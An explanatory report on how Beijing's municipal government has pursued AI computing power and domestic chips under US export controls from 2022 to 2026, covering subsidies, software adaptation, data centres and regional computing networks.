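# Beijing's municipal AI and computing policy under US chip export controls

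## What did the US chip controls restrict, and what can Beijing's city government do about it?

Beijing's city government uses plans, subsidies and building programmes to try to supply local AI companies and research institutes with computing power. This policy took its present direction after October 2022, when the United States began to require licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology ("the bureau"), which oversees industry, digital infrastructure and computing power, is mainly responsible for the policy. Many of China's most advanced AI companies and institutes are based in the city, so a chip shortage there is a national problem as well as a local one. News reports use "Beijing" for both the municipal and the national government, so here "the city" means the municipal government and "the central government"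 means the national one.

### Chips and units

The restricted chips are accelerators, processors that do a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is their leading designer. Training an AI model can take thousands of accelerators running for weeks. Developers also need accelerators to run the finished model for users, which is called inference.

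Chinese officials count this kind of capacity separately, as intelligent computing (智能算力). The Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) defines total computing power as the sum of general-purpose computing, intelligent computing and supercomputing. Computing power is measured in arithmetic operations per second. A petaflop, written P in Chinese plans, is a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second, and an exaflop, written EFLOPS, is a thousand petaflops (10^18). The ministry's national target for 2025 was more than 300 exaflops, with intelligent computing at 35% of the total, or roughly 105 exaflops.

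The ministry's definition does not specify a numerical precision. Accelerators work faster on shorter numbers, typically twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so two totals in exaflops are comparable only if both use the same precision.

"Autonomous and controllable" (自主可控) is the Chinese policy term for technology whose supply and operation foreigners cannot cut off. It is stricter than "domestic chip", which means an accelerator that a Chinese company designed, wherever it is made. If a Beijing company designs a chip and a Taiwanese factory makes it with American tools, the chip is domestic, but the US government can still block its delivery.

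### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department runs export controls through an agency called the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters needed a licence from 21 October 2022 to send an accelerator to China if it met two conditions together:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more;
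- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.

A chip reaches 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. In the units of the Chinese plans, the 16-bit figure is 0.3 petaflops, so an exaflop takes about 3,300 chips at the threshold. The department announced a "presumption of denial" for most applications, saying that China was using advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard chips for training large models at the time, met both conditions.

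Nvidia responded with weaker versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. It cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Link speed matters in training, where thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. The rule applied only to chips that met both its link-speed and computing-speed conditions, so the slower link was enough to exempt the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

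The Commerce Department closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed condition. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly its performance relative to its area. Officials added the density test to prevent further workarounds. The revised rule covered the A800 and H800. It took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From the same date, exporters also needed a licence to supply controlled chips to the overseas sites of companies headquartered in China, so a Beijing company could not avoid the control by taking delivery in Singapore. The Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*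 (2026) restates this requirement.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer computing cores but fast memory, which suits it to inference. In April 2025 the US government required Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell it. By August the government had approved sales in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. By then the Chinese government was also an obstacle. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the central government's internet regulator, raised security concerns about the H20 in July. In September the regulator effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

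In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department has judged applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case since 15 January 2026, where it previously presumed denial. The chips must pass through the United States for testing by an independent laboratory, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive. The Congressional Research Service called it debatable whether the statutes allow such a charge. Exporters must also certify that enough chips remain for American buyers and show that they have safeguards on customers and remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. On 24 February 2026 a Commerce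 Department official told a House committee that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China, as reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Throughout these controls, Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. A developer in Beijing could send its work over the internet to a data centre in another country, where a foreign company owned the chips. The Commerce Department moved against this practice in November 2026. The stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to align protections on remote use with those on physical shipment.

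According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule has since 19 November required a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will serve a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the product of speed and bit length used in the 2022 rule. That equals 2,500 chips exactly at the 4,800 per-chip threshold, or 750 petaflops at 16 bits. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked sites. Operators that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The department also imposed licence requirements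 on advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded qualifying American companies there.

### Beijing organisations on the Entity List

The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of organisations that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to provide the Beijing chip designers on this list with any item covered by US export rules, including chips too weak to need a licence for other Chinese buyers.

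The US Commerce Department added Cambricon, a Beijing designer of accelerators, to its Entity List on 16 December 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) names ten Cambricon companies and the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing laboratory that Cambricon grew out of. The department accused them of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods to support China's military modernisation.

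The US Commerce Department added Moore Threads, a GPU designer also based in Beijing, to the Entity List on 17 October 2023. The Federal Register (2023) lists its Beijing company among several related firms. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2023), all 13 entities in that round belonged to either Moore Threads or Biren, a Shanghai competitor with a Beijing subsidiary. The department added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, in January 2025, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with city backing, in March 2025.

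Listing mainly limits what a model developer such as Zhipu can buy. For a chip designer, it also threatens production. Companies like Cambricon and Moore Threads own no chip factories and rely on contract manufacturers, known as foundries. The Commerce Department gave both companies a designation that extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that, under the 2023 listings, a foundry needs a US licence before it may send finished chips to the company that designed them.

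In December 2024 the department also placed China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most accelerators. In May 2025 it acted against Huawei, the Shenzhen company whose Ascend chips are among the main Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials judged Huawei to have developed the Ascend chips in breach of US controls and warned that using them would also be a violation. A data centre that replaces Nvidia chips with Chinese ones avoids the licence requirement for finished American chips, but its suppliers still face US controls on manufacturing and memory.

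### What the city can decide

Beijing ranks as a province, and its government has a province's budget and departments. The bureau drafts the city's plans for chips and data centres, including the targets for domestic chips. The Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission, the city's planning department, handles investment projects and reviews how much energy a proposed data centre would use. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission handles research funding and operates as one organisation with the administrative committee of Zhongguancun, the city's science park. District governments find sites, offer their own subsidies and often invest in computing centres through companies they control.

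These responsibilities overlap in practice. In spring 2023 the city published two policy documents on general-purpose AI. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* describes their main computing measure as a joint task of the city's science and economic departments. The departments were to arrange a "computing partnership" between Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center, so that the city's large-model developers could use combined and subsidised capacity. City officials described the need for computing power as "urgent", and also planned to use capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, which are outside the city's authority.

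Beijing's city government can pay part of a developer's computing bill, bring owners of computing capacity together, provide land and electricity, and attach conditions to its own funding. It cannot obtain a US licence for Zhipu or secure foundry capacity for Cambricon.

### What only the central government can decide

China's central government controls imports through the customs service, and it also oversees the regulators that acted against Nvidia in 2025. In addition to the internet regulator's warnings, the State Administration for Market Regulation, the national competition authority, announced in September 2025 that Nvidia had violated the conditions of an earlier merger approval. Beijing's city government cannot overrule either regulator, so it cannot promise a local company that an American chip will be available, even when the US government has licensed the sale.

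The central government has also discouraged purchases that remain legal. After the US decision on the H200, CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reported that Chinese officials were encouraging companies to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary". This may partly explain why Nvidia had sold no H200s by late February, though the US conditions were demanding enough to cause delay on their own. The pressure appears to be stronger on state-funded data centres. Press reports in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, described central government guidance that new data centres with state funding use only domestic chips. If the guidance works as described, a computing centre that the city helps to finance has little choice of supplier.

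This is a harder line than the central government took in 2023. In that year's action plan, the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other central bodies called for "autonomous and controllable" solutions to emerge gradually, and encouraged builders to use secure and trustworthy hardware and software. The plan has eight numerical indicators, covering areas such as total capacity, network delay and storage, but none concerns where chips come from. The ministry asked local governments to write implementation plans suited to their own conditions. This left cities room to set their own chip targets, as Beijing did.

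By June 2026 the central government was planning on a much larger scale. Udinmwen (2026), in *China wants to spend nearly $300 billion on a national data center*, reported a $295 billion programme for a national network of data centres that would run mostly on Chinese chips. National policy, municipal policy and the US controls now all push data centres towards Chinese chips, which makes the city's own contribution hard to isolate. A Beijing data centre might use Cambricon or Huawei accelerators because of a city subsidy, an instruction from a ministry, or the lack of any Nvidia chips to buy.

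## What do the city's plans say about Chinese-made chips?

Beijing's city government began urging AI developers to use domestic chips in April 2023, about two and a half years before the reported central guidance on state-funded data centres. It later added a target for 2027, a subsidy for chip buyers and funding for the software that domestic chips need. Its plans give few figures for the chips themselves.

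### The 2023 AI plan

In a draft plan for AI development from 2023 to 2025, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）（征求意见稿）*, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission proposed replacing foreign AI chips. It listed dependence on others for some key technologies among the city's weaknesses. One of its five goals was national substitution (国产替代), the replacement of foreign products with Chinese ones. By 2025, it wanted domestic AI chips and deep-learning frameworks, the software used to build and train models, to have a "significantly" larger market share. It also wanted computing chips and other "choke points", where a foreign supplier could hold up the whole industry, to become "basically" autonomous and controllable.

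The city set no figure for either goal, although in the same draft it set one of 300 billion yuan for the size of its core AI industry. The word "basically" (基本) also left officials free to decide how much foreign dependence to accept.

To reach these goals, the city planned to support research on powerful training chips, low-power chips for devices and new chip designs. It would also "actively guide" companies developing large models to try domestic chips or use them at scale. The draft sets no quota for these companies and no penalty for those that stay with Nvidia. The city also wanted a consortium to build a "full-stack" domestic system, with Chinese products at every level from the chip to the finished model, and to train a generative model on it.

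The city government issued the final plan on 30 May 2023 and kept the main chip provisions. Global Times' *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023) lists import substitution, a larger market share for Chinese chips, self-sufficiency in computing chips by 2025 and guidance to model developers. An English summary by the city government also includes the full-stack consortiums.

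The differences from the draft appear to be mostly in tone. The English summary refers to breakthroughs in "key technological fields", while the draft refers to "choke points". A second English version, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), describes the goal of replacing imports as "a series of independent accomplishments". This wording was probably a translator's choice, since the first summary openly mentions domestic alternatives to imports.

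### The 2027 target and the chip subsidy

On 24 April 2024 the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology published a plan for the city's computing infrastructure from 2024 to 2027. Jiang's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips* described the plan as a draft. By November 2024 the bureau was treating it as official policy and issued *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案*, a scheme for upgrading older data centres, to carry it out. The April text was therefore either already final or became final within months.

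The plan's best-known target is that by 2027 the city should be able to build AI computing centres that are 100% autonomous and controllable (具备100%自主可控智算中心建设能力). The 100% describes a type of centre, so the city could meet the target while operators still run other centres on Nvidia chips.

Some accounts describe the target more broadly. China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*, for example, describes it as "100 percent domestic AI infrastructure". The plan's own language may have encouraged this reading. Jiang quotes another passage, in which the city promises "self-sufficiency over smart computing infrastructure" by 2027, with performance equal to leading domestic standards. Because those standards are domestic, the city could meet them with centres that match the best in China but are slower than those with Nvidia's newest chips.

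The bureau also offered to subsidise companies that buy domestic GPUs for computing services, in proportion to their investment. Jiang notes that the bureau did not say how much it would pay or how it would measure the projects. A company choosing between Nvidia and Cambricon could not tell from the plan how much it would receive.

Beijing's plan doesn't give a rate for its subsidy, but Shanghai later gave one for a similar subsidy. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025) offers projects that install autonomous computing facilities support of up to 10% of their cost. At the full rate, a centre with Chinese chips could cost about 11% more than an equivalent one with foreign chips without leaving its owner worse off.

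If the bureau counts chips made in foreign foundries as domestic, the city may be paying for chips whose supply US controls could still disrupt.

City officials do not always apply the term 自主可控 ("independently controllable") to chips. In July 2024 the bureau and two other city departments adopted a plan for using AI across the economy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024). The departments wanted three to five "independently controllable" foundation models by the end of 2025. A Beijing company could own and control such a model even if it had trained the model entirely on American chips.

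### Why capability differs from market share

Other Chinese cities have set targets for the share of computing power that comes from Chinese chips. Tianjin reportedly aims for more than 60% domestic chips by 2026, and Shanghai for more than 70% autonomous and controllable computing by 2027. These targets apply to equipment in use and may require far more purchases than Beijing's.

Suppose a city has 10 exaflops of Nvidia chips and builds a 1-exaflop centre in which every important part is Chinese. The city has shown that it can build a 100% autonomous centre, but domestic chips provide only 9% of the city's computing power. To reach 60% without retiring any Nvidia chips, it would need 15 exaflops of domestic capacity. To reach 70%, it would need about 23.

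A share target also depends on what officials count. If a city has 60 domestic chips and 40 Nvidia chips that are each twice as fast, domestic chips make up 60% of the chips but only 43% of the computing power. A city could also reach 70% with Chinese accelerators while all its data centres still relied on foreign memory or network equipment. Beijing's target is stricter in this respect, because a fully autonomous centre could not use those parts. But Beijing could meet its target with a single demonstration project, whereas a share target requires operators to keep buying domestic chips as the total grows.

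### The plans of 2026

The city announced a more concrete goal in an AI action plan on 5 January 2026. Wang (2026) reports that Yang Xiuling, head of the city's Development and Reform Commission, said Beijing would "basically" achieve self-sufficiency in computing power and complete a domestic cluster of 100,000 chips within about two years. A cluster is a group of linked chips that can work together on one task. Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026) gives the size as more than 100,000 chips.

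An outsider could in principle check whether such a cluster exists, but its computing power would depend on the speed of its chips as well as their number. If each chip performed 0.3 petaflops at 16 bits, the level at which the 2022 US controls began to apply, 100,000 of them would supply 30 exaflops, while the same number of chips half as fast would supply 15.

The 2026 plan's goal for self-sufficiency resembles the one the city set for 2025 in its 2023 plan, but it covers the supply of computing power as a whole rather than chips and other choke points. Officials probably did not consider the problem solved, since they set a similar goal with a later deadline.

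In August 2026 the city extended its policy to chip production. It plans to use AI in chip design, fabrication, packaging, testing, equipment and materials, according to Li (2026), in *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging*. Local authorities call it China's first dedicated "AI4Chip" policy. EDA, or electronic design automation, is software used to lay out chips. Advanced packaging joins several smaller chips into one unit, which can partly make up for less advanced factories. Beijing's chip designers depend on manufacturers that US controls can reach, a weakness that the policy addresses and a purchase subsidy does not. AI may help engineers improve layouts or find defects sooner, but it cannot replace manufacturing equipment that a factory is unable to buy.

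In September 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government published its plan for the digital economy up to 2030, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*. Officials want domestic technology throughout the city's AI computing infrastructure. They plan a platform for testing successive versions of advanced domestic computing hardware, and they want to improve the city's ability to build clusters of 100,000 chips. The platform could help new chip designers, who often struggle because buyers avoid hardware that hasn't been proven at scale, yet many faults are found only when large customers use it.

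The 2030 plan also includes work on RISC-V instructions for AI computing. RISC-V is an instruction set, a list of the basic commands that a processor can carry out. Because it is open, Chinese designers can use it without a licence from Arm or Intel, whose instruction sets dominate the market, but they still need a factory to make their chips.

One of the city's development zones, Yizhuang, has gone further by promising subsidies for an AI industry that would rely only on Chinese chips, operating systems and open-source frameworks (Jiang, *Beijing pours tens of millions of dollars into fostering Nvidia-free AI ecosystem*). The zone's priorities include high-performance GPUs and RISC-V chips.

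The Beijing Municipal Government set twelve numerical indicators for 2030, but none for the share of domestic chips. The closest is the number of tokens (the small units of text or other data that a model processes) that data centres produce per kilowatt-hour, which the city aims to raise from 5 million in 2025 to 20 million in 2030. Operators could meet this target with chips from any country.

### Software adaptation and FlagOS

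A company that replaces Nvidia chips with Chinese ones must also change the software between its models and the chips. *大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists an incomplete and highly dependent software stack among five main challenges for China's high-density computing. By 2023, the city's final AI plan already called for adapting domestic software and hardware to each other, according to Beijing Business Today's *北京将推动国产人工智能芯片突破* (2023).

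The work has several steps:

- A developer writes a model in a framework, as a series of mathematical operations such as matrix multiplication.
- For each operation, the framework calls a small program, known as an operator or kernel, that suits a particular type of chip.
- A compiler translates this program into the chip's own instructions.
- When many chips share the work, communication software passes results between them.

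Nvidia has spent many years developing this software for its own chips. On another chip, the model will not run if an operator is missing, and a poorly written operator can leave much of the chip idle. Engineers also have to check the results, because small differences in how chips round numbers can build up over weeks of training and produce a worse model.

China has many chip designers, which multiplies the work of adapting AI models to their chips. Developers who want to run ten models on six makers' chips need 60 adaptations if they handle each combination separately. With a common software layer between the models and the chips, each model and each chip needs only one adaptation, or 16 in total.

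FlagOS (众智FlagOS) is an open-source attempt to build this common layer. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops it with partner companies and support from the city. Its shared operators, compilers and communication software let developers move a model to another maker's chips with fewer changes. The academy and its partners announced version 2.0 on 27 March 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026).

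By then, engineers had used FlagOS to complete training runs on chips from Cambricon, Moore Threads, Hygon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Kunlunxin, according to Huanqiu's *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛* (2026). Huawei is not among these six Chinese makers. In one run, a cluster of about a thousand Hygon chips trained a model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Huanqiu reports that the training results on each chip closely matched those from leading international platforms. This is good evidence that the software works, but it does not show that the domestic chips were as fast or as cheap to use.

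The clusters in these tests were also about a hundredth the size of the one the city wants to build. Training on a larger cluster is harder partly because chip failures interrupt it more often. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 1,000 would have a failure about every 44 hours. A cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 26 minutes, and its software would have to recover each time without losing much work.

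The city plans to pay companies to adopt FlagOS. In September 2026 the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission published a list of projects it proposes to fund, *2026年度“中央引导地方”及“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单*. The Beijing developer ModelBest would adapt its MiniCPM models to FlagOS, and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom would use FlagOS to adapt large models to domestic chips. Several other projects concern robots. The money appears to come partly from a central government programme for local research.

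Like Beijing, Shanghai planned a centre for adapting software to domestically developed AI chips, according to the municipal government's *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案* (2024).

### Are the plans a response to US controls?

The city was already promoting Chinese AI chips before the US controls of October 2022. In August 2021, the Beijing Municipal Government published *北京市“十四五”时期高精尖产业发展规划*, a plan for its high-tech industries up to 2025. The plan acknowledges choke points in the city's supply chains. It proposes research on AI chips and frameworks to create an autonomous and controllable AI industry, and calls for domestic suppliers to provide a larger share of components. It also mentions RISC-V, though for blockchain chips.

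The 2021 plan shows that the US controls of 2022 did not create the goal of self-sufficiency. It does not show what the city would have done without any American pressure, since the US government had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. In May 2023 the Beijing Municipal Government presented its *Several Policies and Measures of Beijing Municipality on Accelerating the Development* (2023), which support domestic information technology, as a way of carrying out the 2021 plan.

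The city's treatment of chip buyers changed after 2022. In the AI and semiconductor sections of the 2021 plan, the Beijing Municipal Government promised to help companies develop chips but did not ask AI developers to use them. In April 2023 it asked developers to use these chips, and a year later it offered the purchase subsidy.

The timing fits both the export controls and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 the bureau issued a white paper in which it promised to help leading companies build a rival to ChatGPT, according to TechNode's *Beijing city government announces plan to support AI development* (2023). In May 2023 Jiang reported that a further city policy aimed at "grabbing and seizing" opportunities in large language models, and linked the renewed interest in AI to rivalry with the United States. ChatGPT's release can explain why the city suddenly wanted more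 computing power, but it explains the preference for Chinese chips less well, since Nvidia could still legally sell the A800 and H800 in China that spring.

In an explanatory note to the April 2023 draft, *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*, officials at the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission cited national policy decisions on AI as their reason for the plan and did not mention US controls. This omission is weak evidence that the controls were unimportant, because the draft itself refers to foreign control of key technologies. The German research institute MERICS describes national self-reliance in science and technology as an old goal that China's leaders held to more firmly as foreign restrictions grew.

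Heide examined two other city policies from spring 2023, both on general-purpose AI, and judged that US controls had "likely heightened" the difficulty of obtaining computing power. Heide also called the city's concern a clear signal that the controls were obstructing Chinese industrial policy. The first judgement is safer, because ChatGPT had increased demand for accelerators worldwide and developers in Beijing would probably have faced a shortage anyway. The policies Heide studied also dealt mainly with access to computing power, so they are better evidence of a shortage than of the reasons for preferring domestic chips.

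The controls probably turned an existing research goal into a policy aimed at buyers. The subsidy's timing supports this interpretation, since the bureau proposed it in April 2024, about five months after the A800 and H800 became subject to licensing. Private companies had their own reasons to switch, and Caixin Global's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China's Five-Year Plan* (2025) credits the controls with prompting domestic substitutes such as Cambricon's and Huawei's chips.

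The cause of the 2026 plans is harder to judge, because by then the central government was also demanding domestic chips. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* presents his call as a response to export controls by the United States and its allies. After that, the city had a political reason to promote domestic chips even if American ones became available again.

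## How does the city build and share computing power, and how much does it have?

Beijing's city government pays part of developers' bills for renting computing power, backs large data centres and links the city to computing capacity in other provinces. In mid-2026 the bureau reported a total capacity of 82,000 petaflops, nearly four times the figure at the end of 2024. The total includes both Chinese and American chips.

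### The computing partnership and its subsidies

In May 2023 the bureau and two other city agencies launched a partnership programme for general-purpose AI with 39 founding members. Alibaba Cloud was one of two computing partners, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*. Baidu and 360 Security Technology joined as model developers. Other companies could join by application or invitation.

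Heide read the policy documents as giving the city's large-model teams priority for the subsidised capacity that Alibaba Cloud was to pool with the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center. A draft policy from the same month described a wider group of users that included local universities, research institutes and smaller companies, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Beijing to provide computing resources to AI firms*. Heide gives no budget, and it is unclear whether the city reserved capacity in advance or only paid part of each user's bill.

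At a briefing in January 2026, a bureau official gave a total for computing subsidies since 2023, but two state media outlets reported different figures. China Daily put it at over 700 million yuan (about $100 million), and CGTN (2026) at more than 7 billion. Both said the money had cut computing costs by more than 15% for nearly 100 companies. The lower figure is more plausible, because it averages about 7 million yuan per company, while the higher one averages about 70 million, far above the limits in the bureau's current rules. CGTN may have mistranslated the Chinese unit 亿, which means a hundred million.

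The bureau now pays through "computing vouchers" (算力券), which work as refunds. A company or research institute registered in Beijing rents computing power, then applies for part of the cost. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology set these limits for computing delivered between 8 September 2025 and 31 March 2026:

| Applicant or project | Maximum share of the bill | Maximum payment (yuan) |
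|---|---|---|
| AI research institutes working on topics such as robotics or AI for science | 50% | 30 million |
| Priority industrial and software projects with computing contracts of at least 20 million yuan | 20% | 5 million |
| Open-source projects | 20% | 1 million |
| Models newly registered in 2026 | 10% | 300,000 |

The refund for an industrial project reaches its limit at a contract of 25 million yuan. On a contract of 200 million yuan, it would cover only 2.5% of the bill, so the vouchers do little for companies training the largest models. The supplier must have no ownership or management ties to the applicant, which prevents a company from collecting subsidies by renting from itself.

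The bureau refuses support for computing equipment that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. It names no chips, but this condition could exclude Nvidia's H20, which the national internet regulator criticised in 2025. Zhongguancun Science City, a technology district in Haidian, proposed favouring domestic computing power more directly in its draft *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*. Model developers there could recover up to 50% of their spending on domestic computing power, normally up to 20 million yuan a year. The district would spend up to 300 million yuan a year on computing subsidies.

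### The scheduling platform

In its 2023 measures on general-purpose AI, the Beijing Municipal Government planned a single platform to manage computing power from several cloud companies and several types of chip. It also wanted better optical links between local clusters and closer coordination with computing capacity around the city.

A test platform was running in Beijing by June 2023. Tianyi Cloud (2023), China Telecom's cloud business, said it could find and allocate general-purpose, AI and supercomputing capacity from different providers. It is not clear whether the city's own service grew out of this test. The bureau's 2026 voucher rules name a Beijing platform for computing interconnection and operation (北京市算力互联互通和运行服务平台), where developers can list open-source projects that need subsidised computing.

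The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), in *智能算力服务研究报告*, describes how such platforms work in general. Each provider registers its capacity under a standard identifier, similar to a web address, which records the equipment's location and type. A gateway translates users' requests into a form each provider's system can handle. The scheduler then matches each job to suitable chips, and the network carries the data to them.

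Sharing computing power across sites works well when each job fits at one site. The scheduler can send one company's job to Haidian and another's to Hebei, and the two jobs can run independently. Splitting a single training job between chip types or distant sites is much harder.

The academy says the cost of rewriting code to move a model between manufacturers' chips is huge. Even after engineers adapt the code, the slowest chips can hold back the rest. In the most common form of training, each chip processes part of the data, and all of them then combine their results before the next step. Suppose a job splits its work equally among 500 fast chips and 500 that are half as fast. The fast chips are idle half the time, and the cluster performs like 1,000 slow chips. Engineers can give the fast chips more work, but they must then balance memory and communication across two kinds of hardware.

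Distance also causes a problem because the chips exchange so much data. A model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the one trained on Hygon chips with FlagOS, produces 64 gigabytes of corrections after each step if each number takes 16 bits. Two sites connected by a single 400-gigabit-per-second line would need about 1.3 seconds to exchange them. If a step takes only a few seconds, the chips lose much of their working time. Developers can exchange results less often or compress them, but this may reduce the quality of the model.

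Company executives disagree somewhat about how practical it is to link computing capacity in different places. Tang Daosheng, head of Tencent's cloud business, told the China Securities Journal (2026) that a computing network requires far more than adding capacity, because operators must match each type of work to suitable computing and storage at a suitable distance from its data. Fang Lei, whose company Jiuzhang rents out computing power, was more optimistic, saying that fast private networks let a model developer combine capacity from two suppliers in different places. But he thought users should combine it themselves, because they care most about the cost. If he is right, a city platform may be more useful for finding capacity than for controlling how large developers use it.

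### Two large facilities

The city's 2023 measures also named two building projects, one in Haidian and one in Chaoyang.

Construction of the Beijing AI Public Computing Platform in Haidian began on 15 September 2023. The operator switched on a 3,500-petaflop cluster in March 2024 and announced on 2 March 2025 that an expansion had taken it past 10,000 petaflops. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) describes it as the largest single cluster in the city, suitable for models with a trillion parameters. The cluster's monitoring system predicts hardware failures, and the city reports that over 99% of training tasks finish.

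The announcement compares the cluster to five million high-performance notebooks but doesn't name the chip manufacturer or give the number of chips. If its computing power is measured at 16-bit precision, the cluster could contain about 10,000 Nvidia H100s or several times as many slower chips.

The Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center is in Jiuxianqiao, Chaoyang. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Construction of Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center Completed* (2025) reported its completion that February. It describes the site as an exascale centre, meaning at least 1,000 petaflops, but does not mention its chips. The building also has space for start-ups and for companies to share data under controlled conditions.

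Beidian Shuzhi (北电数智), an AI company that the city owns through Beijing Electronics Holding, operates the centre. According to the company's description of the project in CCIDnet's *2024年度产业数字服务优秀案例汇编*, it planned a cluster of 10,000 accelerators and wanted to pool several types of chip. It also planned to test how well each type ran different applications, so that customers would have evidence before choosing a domestic chip.

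Beidian Shuzhi promotes a "full-stack" Chinese AI service, but it also describes a neutral platform that manages both domestic and foreign chips to fill gaps in supply. It does not name the manufacturers or say what share of the chips is domestic. The centre therefore supports the city's policy on domestic chips but may not be fully domestic itself, so it does not prove that the city has met its 2027 target for building autonomous centres.

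With 10,000 accelerators running at 0.3 petaflops each, the threshold in the 2022 US controls, the centre would have roughly 3,000 petaflops. To match the Haidian platform's 10,000 petaflops, each chip would have to be about as fast as an H100.

### Computing power from outside the city

Beijing's plans increasingly rely on data centres elsewhere. In its digital economy plan for 2026–2030, the Beijing Municipal Government proposes a "Galaxy" computing corridor (银河算廊) of very large clusters. The sites include Yanqing and Changping in northern Beijing, Wuqing in Tianjin, Zhangjiakou and Langfang in Hebei, and places in Inner Mongolia and Shanxi. A scheduling hub would distribute training and inference work among the clusters.

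The plan sets maximum delays of 1 millisecond within Beijing, 3 milliseconds to the surrounding area and 5 milliseconds to the west. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, not counting delays from network equipment. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is about 400 kilometres from Beijing in a straight line, so a signal could in principle make the round trip in 4 milliseconds.

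Officials also want to use capacity in Ningxia and Qinghai, according to China Daily. Xining, the capital of Qinghai, is about 1,300 kilometres from Beijing, so a signal takes at least 6.5 milliseconds one way, and the 5-millisecond limit cannot apply there. The delay hardly matters for training, because a developer can send the data once and leave the job running. It matters more for banks and other customers that need quick responses.

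People's Daily (2026) describes a data centre in Yanjiao, Hebei, just over the border from Beijing. Its Beijing operator worried that financial and research customers would reject a site outside the capital, so it chose a town close to the city. Even Beijing's western fifth ring road is only about 100 kilometres away. A research institute in Haidian can now send a training instruction to the data centre in a millisecond.

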